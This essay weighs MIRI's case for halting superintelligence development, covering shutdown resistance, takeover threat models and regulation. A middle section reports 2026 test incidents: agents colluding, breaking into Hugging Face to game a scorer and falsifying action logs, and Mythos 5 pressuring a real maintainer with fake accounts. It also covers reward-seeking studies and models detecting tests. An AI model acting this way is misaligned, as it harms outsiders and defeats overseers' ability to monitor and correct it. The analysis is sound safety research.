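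The numbers are only an illustration, and nobody can count problems that haven't appeared yet. Both commenters accepted that the first AI able to take over would be a new situation, but they disagreed about how well earlier lessons would apply to it. The defender also conceded that if a couple more years of testing would be enough, the world might be able to get them through something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown.

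### A failure might be impossible to correct

Engineers usually cope with surprises by fixing what went wrong and trying again. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from losing that chance, because nobody would be left to try again after a superintelligence killed everyone. He writes that with unlimited retries, people would figure out within a hundred years which ideas work.

This assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would resist correction. MIRI argues that it would, for almost any goal. A system can't achieve its goal if its developers switch it off or replace that goal, so a capable system would treat both as obstacles, even without a survival instinct. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without also trying to cause the shutdown.

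One critic of MIRI's strategy thinks there may be a way around this. Developers could make following instructions the AI's central goal, so that "stop" would be one more instruction. If the AI became more capable slowly, they could correct it at each stage and use its help to prepare the next. A commenter on the critic's post doubted there would be time, arguing that an AI able to help much with alignment would already be about as creative as humanity, and that whatever had made it so creative would probably keep making it smarter. The critic had expected slow progress, so the two disagreed partly about how fast AI would improve.

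Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Simpler AI systems could watch a more capable one for signs of malice, and tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would limit what it could do. Other AI systems might also oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those systems on humanity's side either.

Kraus also finds parts of the book's takeover story hard to believe. In the story, a company builds an AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet the company does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. California has since adopted SB 53, and the leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities. These precautions make an unnoticed takeover somewhat less likely, but they don't show that anyone could correct a superintelligence.

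### No one can say where the danger begins

MIRI thinks that nobody knows when an AI is about to become dangerous, and that developers therefore can't rely on stopping just before that point. AI companies have little ability to predict what their next generation of models will be able to do, so MIRI compares superintelligence to a bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time.

Yudkowsky describes several kinds of AI that would be past the danger point. One could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and another could manipulate any human it could talk to. Whether an AI can do such things depends partly on the world around it, such as how secure other people's computers are. A forecast of a model's test scores, or even a complete description of the model, might therefore not be enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

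Some critics think MIRI's argument relies on a sharp boundary between safe and dangerous AI that may not exist. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI as either too weak to help much with alignment or already too dangerous to trust. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp boundary between AI that is safe to study and AI that can kill everyone. If there is no such boundary, developers might be able to use each generation of AI to help align the next.

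MIRI's argument doesn't strictly need a sharp boundary, as the dragon example was meant to show, but the speed of AI progress does affect how confident MIRI can be. *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outperforms humans at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A reader on LessWrong gave chess, essay writing and programming as counterexamples, and a commenter who supported the wider argument admitted that the sentence was exaggerated. The reader who gave the counterexamples also thought that three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Applying that reduction to MIRI's estimate of at least a 90% chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response would still leave a serious risk of about 30%.

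### Unsolved, too late or beyond human ability

People who say nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe may mean that alignment is unsolved, that it will not be solved in time, or that humans at their present ability cannot solve it.

The most widely held of these claims is that alignment is unsolved, and people inside AI companies hold it too. When OpenAI set up a superintelligence team in July 2023, it wrote that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent system and that new breakthroughs were needed. It disbanded the team ten months later. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at Anthropic, makes the same claim, though its author considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Both companies kept building more capable models, so people can accept this claim without concluding that development should stop.

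MIRI as an organisation goes further, writing in its 2024 update that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) wrote of keeping the brakes on frontier AI for "a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. In *The Problem*, MIRI suggests that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers.

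Some people who expect alignment to come too late do not think it is extraordinarily hard. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that the work is 10% to 20% done and that it is probably easier than the Apollo programme, but still not on track to finish before superintelligence arrives. It calls for the field to grow more than twice as fast and, if possible, for more time. Soares has also called alignment a fairly normal scientific problem, but he is pessimistic because hardly anyone seems to be working on the hard parts, and because people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have had long to study it.

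The argument for a halt depends mostly on this claim about time. The MIRI staff member who defended the 2024 update would have been much less keen on government intervention had they not believed it. If researchers were likely to solve the problem next year, it would call for a short delay at most.

Soares and Yudkowsky go further than MIRI does as an organisation. They doubt that humans at their present ability can solve alignment, so they would prefer to make people smarter first. Their book makes a slightly weaker claim, that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Knowledge can grow during a halt, whereas raising human intelligence would be a separate project.

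Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that ordinary human science could solve the problem of making AI safe if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he thinks that having to succeed on the first critical try would be a terrible threat to humanity even without a deadline. If he is right, time alone would not make a halt succeed.

### How sure can anyone be?

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at 90% or more without an aggressive policy response, and Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. Other people who take the danger seriously give lower or much vaguer figures. Hinton has called 10% over twenty years a reasonable number for advising governments, but has also said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence team, put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe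 between 10% and 90%.

Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI since 2011, thought it unlikely that anyone could be so certain this far ahead about how difficult alignment would be. Dai had not read everything MIRI had written on the subject but found the existing arguments unconvincing, and nobody had answered a specific doubt Dai had written down. Dai also feared that if MIRI was wrong, everyone who had called for a pause would lose credibility too.

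The disagreement among experts supports Dai. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* observes that Christiano and Rohin Shah, another long-standing alignment researcher, know MIRI's arguments well and still give much lower estimates. It concludes that the field probably doesn't yet understand the central questions well.

A commenter under that post suggested that the gap arises because many alignment researchers would give a probability above 80% to some or most of MIRI's claims about how powerful minds must work, whereas people at MIRI give more than 95% to all of them. If an argument needed five independent claims to be true, 95% confidence in each would make the conclusion about 77% likely (0.95⁵), while 80% would make it about 33% likely (0.8⁵). The real claims are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how far apart two people can end up when they agree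 on most points.

The reader who thought that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches suspected that MIRI had some basic concepts wrong. If so, MIRI is mistaking the limits of its own framework for the limits of the problem. This criticism is harder to dismiss because Yudkowsky himself writes that alignment researchers would have no way of recognising real progress if it happened. If he is right, outsiders have little way to check his judgement that almost none has happened.

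Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution by itself would be too dangerous to trust, and that humans couldn't tell which of its proposals were right. Kraus accepts that current chatbots make things up and have alignment problems, but finds it hard to rule out an AI that is good enough to be useful and safe enough not to kill anyone. Nobody has built an AI at that level, so neither side has been able to test its claim. Kraus calls Yudkowsky's confidence premature, but also thinks it is far too early for the sceptics to conclude that they are right.

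A MIRI staff member gave Dai a more modest answer, writing that governments can more easily find strong evidence that alignment is unsolved, that experts don't agree on how to solve it, and that most leaders in the field seem to see a serious chance of failing to solve it in time. Showing governments that a solution is generations away is much harder, the staff member wrote.

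## Do recent failures show missing knowledge or known safeguards left unused?

The MIRI staff member who answered Dai thought governments could fairly easily find evidence that alignment is unsolved. In 2026, AI systems from several companies attacked other people's computers during tests, which gave governments a lot of material to examine. Each failure raises the questions of why the system attempted something harmful and why nothing stopped it. Engineers know many ways to keep a program off the internet, so when nothing stops an attack, the reason is often neglect. Training a system that wouldn't attempt the attack is an alignment problem, where missing knowledge may matter more than neglect.

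The systems in these cases were mostly agents, AI models that work through long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. An agent usually writes out its reasoning as it works. Investigators rely heavily on this record, called the chain of thought, though it doesn't always show what drove an action.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, which were meant to cut them off from the internet and each other. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

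Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on a six-day investigation at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the task and unethical, but they joined in because it would help the group.

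Many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as set. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. They make up 22% of the tasks in ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Agents in training began leaving messages for one another in May, and by 26 May an internal team had noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI took offline and partly secured before restarting its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

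Stricter isolation would probably have prevented the break-in. After the incident, OpenAI at first cut off all outbound network access from this research environment. It could have done so in May, though this would have hampered its research somewhat. The environment already had ordinary isolation, but the agents got past it by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concludes that each protection needs independent backups, which is standard advice in computer security.

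Monitoring might also have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its programmers' use of AI and not on research runs. According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they let the run continue.

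These measures would have contained the agents without changing what they were trying to do. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the main model involved. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but finds it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended and to distinguish cheating from the clever shortcuts it wants models to find.

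The break-in itself is mainly evidence of unused safeguards, since known precautions would probably have stopped it. The agents' behaviour is better evidence of missing knowledge, because OpenAI has worked on this kind of cheating for a decade and still can't reliably train models out of it. Even so, the company had untried options. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task.

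Monitoring may also not keep working as well as OpenAI expects. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents they studied had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. These were small, obvious attempts aimed at the automatic scorer, and the agents rarely tried to hide anything from people. But a monitor that reads such records would be much less useful against agents that did try to hide things from people.

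### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on tasks much like those in ExploitGym. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

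Here too, people had left out simple precautions. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. AISI has since tightened its network controls and monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

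Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It may have made an honest mistake, and might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident offline, with another program imitating the internet's responses. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

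The added information made no difference to the attack rate, and Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 additions. Yet in separate runs, the researchers gave it the same summaries and asked about the maintainer, and after about four additions it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task.

When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit ban usually worked, whereas the facts that should have made it unnecessary had no visible effect. The ban is worth including, but a 12% failure rate is too high for it to be the only safeguard.

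Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engages in a kind of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. They suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, and that Anthropic's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult work than to direct questions. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

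This case is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 alignment training, yet the model could recognise a harmful act without avoiding it. This fits MIRI's point that a model can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. Monitors may also fail to catch such behaviour. Anthropic judged that its own monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in an earlier incident, because the model's bad reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

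That earlier incident was one of four in which Claude models broke into real systems, and these are the clearest examples of known safeguards going unused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to one outside partner's tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them some. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The size of that search is somewhat reassuring, although an earlier, much smaller search had missed the fourth incident.

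### Doing what the grader rewards

Both sets of agents seemed to put completing or passing their tasks ahead of what the people running the tests wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how training might produce this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As in MIRI's example of the helpful model and the one that seeks good ratings, the model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever the grader rewards. These look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

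Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish a model that cares about its developers' wishes from one that seeks reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cared about its developers' wishes would do what the leaders preferred in both cases, while a reward-seeker would do what the grader rewarded.

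They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The effect of what the model had learned about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

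To check whether the later model had simply become more suggestible, the researchers ran similar tests on harmless questions of programming style, some with the grader on one side and some without a grader. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, but its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

This is good evidence that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities can make it give less weight to its developers' wishes, at least on some tasks. It is weaker evidence about finished products, because the run included no safety training and the conflict between grader and developers was invented. Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training may not fix the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what a safety grader will reward will score as well as one that shares the developers' aims, so training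 has nothing to penalise. The study did not test that argument.

This is a case of missing knowledge, since no developer is known to have a proven remedy that others are neglecting. But the study narrows the gap a little by giving developers a way to measure something that ordinary tests can't detect. If they don't use it on their next models, they will be failing to adopt a known method.

### Why do some models misbehave so much more than others?

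In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat. Over 25 scenarios, the highest cheating rate was nearly 80 times the lowest, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

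Such a wide spread in cheating rates would be surprising if nobody knew how to reduce cheating. At least one company can apparently build a highly capable model that hardly ever cheats on these tests, so a rate above 50% is avoidable with today's technology. A law requiring every developer to match the best would probably do a lot of good. To that extent, the figures support the view that there is an adoption gap, with known safeguards left unused.

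The cheating rates don't show what the better developers did differently. One Google model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 62.8%, so the difference isn't simply that some companies know a method that others don't. Google may have learned something between the two models or put less effort into one of them. A model may also cheat less because it can solve more of the tasks honestly, or because it detects that someone is testing it.

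Even at the best rate, 0.8%, an agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. That might be tolerable for ordinary office work, especially if people check the results, but it would be a poor reason to trust a system whose first serious failure could not be undone.

A model that scores low on one test may not score low on another. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios like the Mythos 5 incident. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

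| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
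| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's results are the most encouraging in the table. Its models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attempted the attack, and usually gave the right reason for refusing. If better training caused this, Anthropic made major progress towards fixing a serious fault within months. Engineering normally progresses this way, and critics of MIRI expect alignment to do so too.

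OpenAI's models, by contrast, got worse. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it expected practical difficulties, so its perfect score partly reflects limited ability. The more capable GPT-5.6 Sol delivered attacks in 7% of samples, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the same rise, in tests AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's release. Gray Swan's low figure is for the later GPT-6.2 Astra and a different kind of misconduct, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

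Test awareness makes both trends harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might behave better on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models might behave worse there, since they may have refused because they noticed the test. They raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of samples. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from this awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think the question can be settled with their data.

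The spread between models probably means that better methods exist and that developers use them unevenly. It is still uncertain whether those methods make models safer or partly make them better at passing tests, and that uncertainty is part of the knowledge gap.

### What experts make of current methods

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, appeared in February, before these incidents. It describes technical safeguards as improving but still significantly limited. It also warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It finds that companies manage risk very unevenly. Together, these findings support the view that knowledge is missing and that known safeguards are going unused. The report does not recommend a halt or any other policy, because its purpose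 is to summarise evidence for governments.

Surveys of researchers are of limited use here. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. A majority thought the alignment problem was harder than other problems in AI, and most wanted more research on safety. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. Grace and colleagues didn't ask whether existing methods would be enough for superintelligence, and their survey predates the agents in these incidents by more than two years. The results show that worry about alignment is common among researchers, but not that most accept MIRI's premise in full.

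In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, welcomes how well aligned most current models seem, but argues that developers have not yet reached the hardest parts of the problem. People can still read and check much of what a model produces, but this will get harder as models surpass human abilities. Hubinger is especially worried about reinforcement learning on very long tasks, because it could favour systems that seek power as a means to almost any goal.

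The incidents of 2026 partly fit this worry. They involved agents working for a long time on difficult tasks, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the misconduct the longer they reasoned. The agents at OpenAI also gained access to more and more computers. But they seem to have wanted that access only to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they sought lasting power. Hubinger's argument supports more research on oversight and on how models generalise.

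### Every system tested was below superintelligence

After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the main model involved and locked away its weights. Investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and AISI could replay its incident as often as it liked. These responses were possible because the systems were not capable enough to prevent them, while MIRI's central claim is about a system that could prevent such responses.

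The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about superintelligence than they may seem. Present methods would probably produce some alarming failures in 2026 whether they are immature but will eventually work, or will fail completely at higher levels of ability. Since such failures are about equally likely under both views, they shouldn't move anyone far from one to the other. Good results are also weak evidence, because a model that never attacks anyone in 100 scenarios doesn't show how a far more capable successor would behave.

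The trend in behaviour as models become more capable would be a better guide, provided that developers used their best methods throughout and the models could not tell when they were being tested. The second condition is getting harder to meet. Järviniemi and colleagues found that awareness of the simulation rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model has said the situation is simulated. Good conduct from a model that recognises the test is harder to interpret, because a dangerous model would also have reason to behave well.

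## Why would ignorance justify a halt and not stricter rules?

Governments usually deal with a dangerous industry by regulating it. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence, largely because of what nobody knows about it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. No one knows a method that is sufficient to make superintelligence safe.
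2. Regulators know no more about this than developers do.
3. Tests can reveal that an AI is dangerous but cannot yet establish that it is safe.
4. No one knows how far development can go before an AI becomes dangerous.
5. If a superintelligence goes wrong, no one will be able to undo the result.
6. Governments should therefore stop development before it gets that far.

Some AI companies accept the first step and still build more capable models, so the case for a halt depends heavily on the other steps.

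### Could regulators write better rules?

Somebody has to know what stricter rules should require, even if the regulator knows no more than the industry. Yudkowsky and Soares think pooling the world's experts wouldn't help. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of their book's supplement, they write that an international team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any more than a single alchemist can.

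A regulator might avoid this problem by limiting the risk and letting developers decide how to stay under the limit. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that outside assessors hold each frontier company to a maximum existential risk of, for example, 1% a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models what such a limit would require. A limit of 1% a month would still allow a risk of about 11% over a year, slightly more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

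In Gan's scenario, without further safety research, the most capable AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If safety research were half as productive, they would need 34 months, but a rival could overtake the company after 30.

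The scenario relies on forecasters' judgements because nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A regulator who set this limit wouldn't know whether it would delay development by months or stop it indefinitely. A strict rule that made developers prove their systems safe would involve the same uncertainty, and would work much like a halt if safety research is slow enough.

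Some economic theory also supports a hard limit. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who can't tell what a developer is learning about a technology's dangers. They find that the policy that does best in the worst case is to let the developer work freely up to a fixed amount of research and then forbid more. Taxes alone can fail badly, because a developer who sees no disaster grows steadily more optimistic and may carry on when the regulator, given the same evidence, would have stopped.

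This supports a hard stop somewhere, but not necessarily at today's level of AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo want the regulator to move the limit as it learns, and they write that holding up progress forever would be a different kind of tragedy. In their model, the developer also learns something useful along the way, whereas MIRI fears that developers won't learn the most important facts until it is too late.

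Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that officials would eventually stop saying no. They point to Chernobyl, where operators had attempted the same kind of test three times before the disastrous one in 1986, and to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched after several delays, when another would have been awkward. They admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. They also picked two cases that ended in disaster, and regulators who hold firm rarely become famous for it. An American drug regulator did hold firm in the early 1960s, repeatedly refusing to approve thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. Still, the two disasters show that officials sometimes give in, which matters more if they would have to refuse for decades.

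### What does a passed test prove?

Regulators often allow a product once it has passed certain tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this wouldn't work for advanced AI. A model that does something in a test can do at least that much, but a model that fails may still be capable of the task, because the testers may not have found the right way to get it to succeed.

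Their best example is a test of whether models could exploit a common type of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded 5% of the time. Other researchers then gave it better supporting software, and it succeeded 71% of the time on the first attempt and every time when allowed several attempts. Anyone who had based security rules on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

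Barnett and Thiergart think tests for misuse by people could work in principle, as long as the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. They are more pessimistic about tests for harm an AI might do on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester had found or deliberately do badly in the test. Traps that tempt a model to do harm don't prove that it is safe, since it may behave well only because it has spotted the trap.

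*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes a related, more general limit. An evaluator can certify only the differences it can perceive, so an AI that perceives finer differences can give whatever answers the evaluator expects. Improving the evaluator helps, but pressing the AI harder doesn't.

The UK AI Security Institute largely agrees about the limits of such tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes its view that tests can't yet act as a "certification" function, meaning they can't give confident assurance that a system is safe. Barnett and Thiergart limit their claim to tests that judge an AI by its behaviour, so better ways of reading a model's internal workings might not have the same limits.

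This is a strong argument against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one for a halt. Regulators can approve medicines without proof that they are safe for everyone, because doctors report side effects and a regulator can withdraw a drug after it has harmed some patients. That safeguard would fail if a superintelligence killed everyone, because nobody would be left to withdraw it.

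### Why not stop later?

Scher and colleagues argue against the less drastic plan of continuing until AI begins to look dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. They also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous AI, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. Waiting would also allow AI chips to spread further and give states time to build secret facilities.

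Companies' safety policies often assume that a model will show weaker forms of a dangerous ability before it acquires the full one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The full ability could follow the weaker one so quickly that both appear between two rounds of testing, or a single improvement in the model could produce both at once.

In many of the models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the real system to study. If he is right, a halt today would come while researchers have only less informative systems to work on.

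The plan requires developers to recognise an AI that is advanced enough to be worth studying but not yet able to escape them. If MIRI is right that they can't do this, they might go past the safe stopping point without noticing. Stopping early avoids that danger, but nobody knows how early developers would need to stop, and the treaty's limit on training could turn out to be far stricter than necessary.

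The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. MIRI's answer depends on waiting being the worse mistake, because a government that stops too early can start again but may not get another chance if it stops too late. That is a good reason to lean towards caution, though delay also does permanent harm, since many people will die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured.

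### Is a 10% chance of extinction enough?

MIRI's leaders think extinction is very likely if developers go ahead, but readers don't have to agree with them to accept the treaty paper's argument. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that even this is unacceptable. A 10% chance amounts to 800 million expected deaths, since about 8 billion people are alive. They point out that governments impose strict safety measures on nuclear power and other industries to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

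The comparison strongly supports drastic action, but it doesn't show that the action should be a halt. Nuclear regulators lower risk mostly by requiring measures that engineers understand. A halt is the right response to a 10% risk only if less drastic measures wouldn't lower the risk enough.

Bostrom disputes that a 10% risk is obviously too high. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because everyone alive today will die anyway without some medical breakthrough. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

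That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas a halt would delay it. Bostrom's timing models assume that about 2.5% of people die each year until superintelligence arrives, so about 22% of those now alive would die during a ten-year halt. On his measure, the halt wouldn't be worth it even if it eliminated a 10% risk. It would be worth it if it cut the risk from 50% to 25%, because the chance of living to benefit would rise from 50% to about 58% (0.78 × 0.75).

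But the assumed death rate seems too high for the next decade. Bostrom himself says that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, about 7% or 8% of people would die during a ten-year halt before they could benefit from AI, and a halt that removed a 10% risk would be just about worth it.

He also deliberately counts only people who already exist. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and even a small reduction in the risk could justify a very long delay. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's support for rapid development abhorrent in present circumstances. Still, the paper shows that whether 10% is acceptable depends on whose lives count and on what the delay would achieve.

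### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but doesn't think it justifies making a halt the main goal. He describes the risk as high but not extremely high, between about 1% and 40%. He wants governments and researchers to try many measures at once that would each help a little, including ways to slow development when AI starts to speed up AI research.

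MacAskill points out that someone could consistently believe that the risk is 10% and that only a worldwide moratorium could lower it, but he doesn't know anyone who does. This is a good objection to the 10% argument, because people who put the risk as low as 10% usually expect alignment research and ordinary precautions to work fairly well, so more of both should lower it further. MIRI expects ordinary precautions to achieve very little, which is why it puts the risk far above 10%. The treaty paper combines other experts' estimate of the danger with MIRI's low opinion of the alternatives, and few people hold both views.

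MacAskill also worries that demanding a halt does harm. Stopping the leading developers could give others time to catch up, and people who decide that a ban will never happen may give up on AI safety. He once tried to persuade a potential donor to fund AI safety, someone who could have doubled charitable spending on it. The conversation failed because the donor thought AI safety meant stopping AI development, and considered that a stupid idea. This is only one case, but if MacAskill has understood it correctly, the association with a halt lost the field a major potential donor.

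A MIRI staff member replied that MacAskill's relative optimism requires many things to go right. Alignment has to be easy enough to solve with help from AIs too weak to be dangerous, progress has to stay gradual, and even the least careful companies have to be careful enough. The staff member thought nobody could be more than 90% confident in all of this, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. Parents wouldn't put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing. They might if it were the only plane out of a war zone, but they would look desperately for another way out first.

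MacAskill answered that he had never wanted governments to do nothing. He thinks the option to slow AI development in future would be extremely valuable, and he supports government monitoring of AI computing. He and the staff member, who had apologised in advance for any misreading of him on this point, therefore agree on something close to an off switch.

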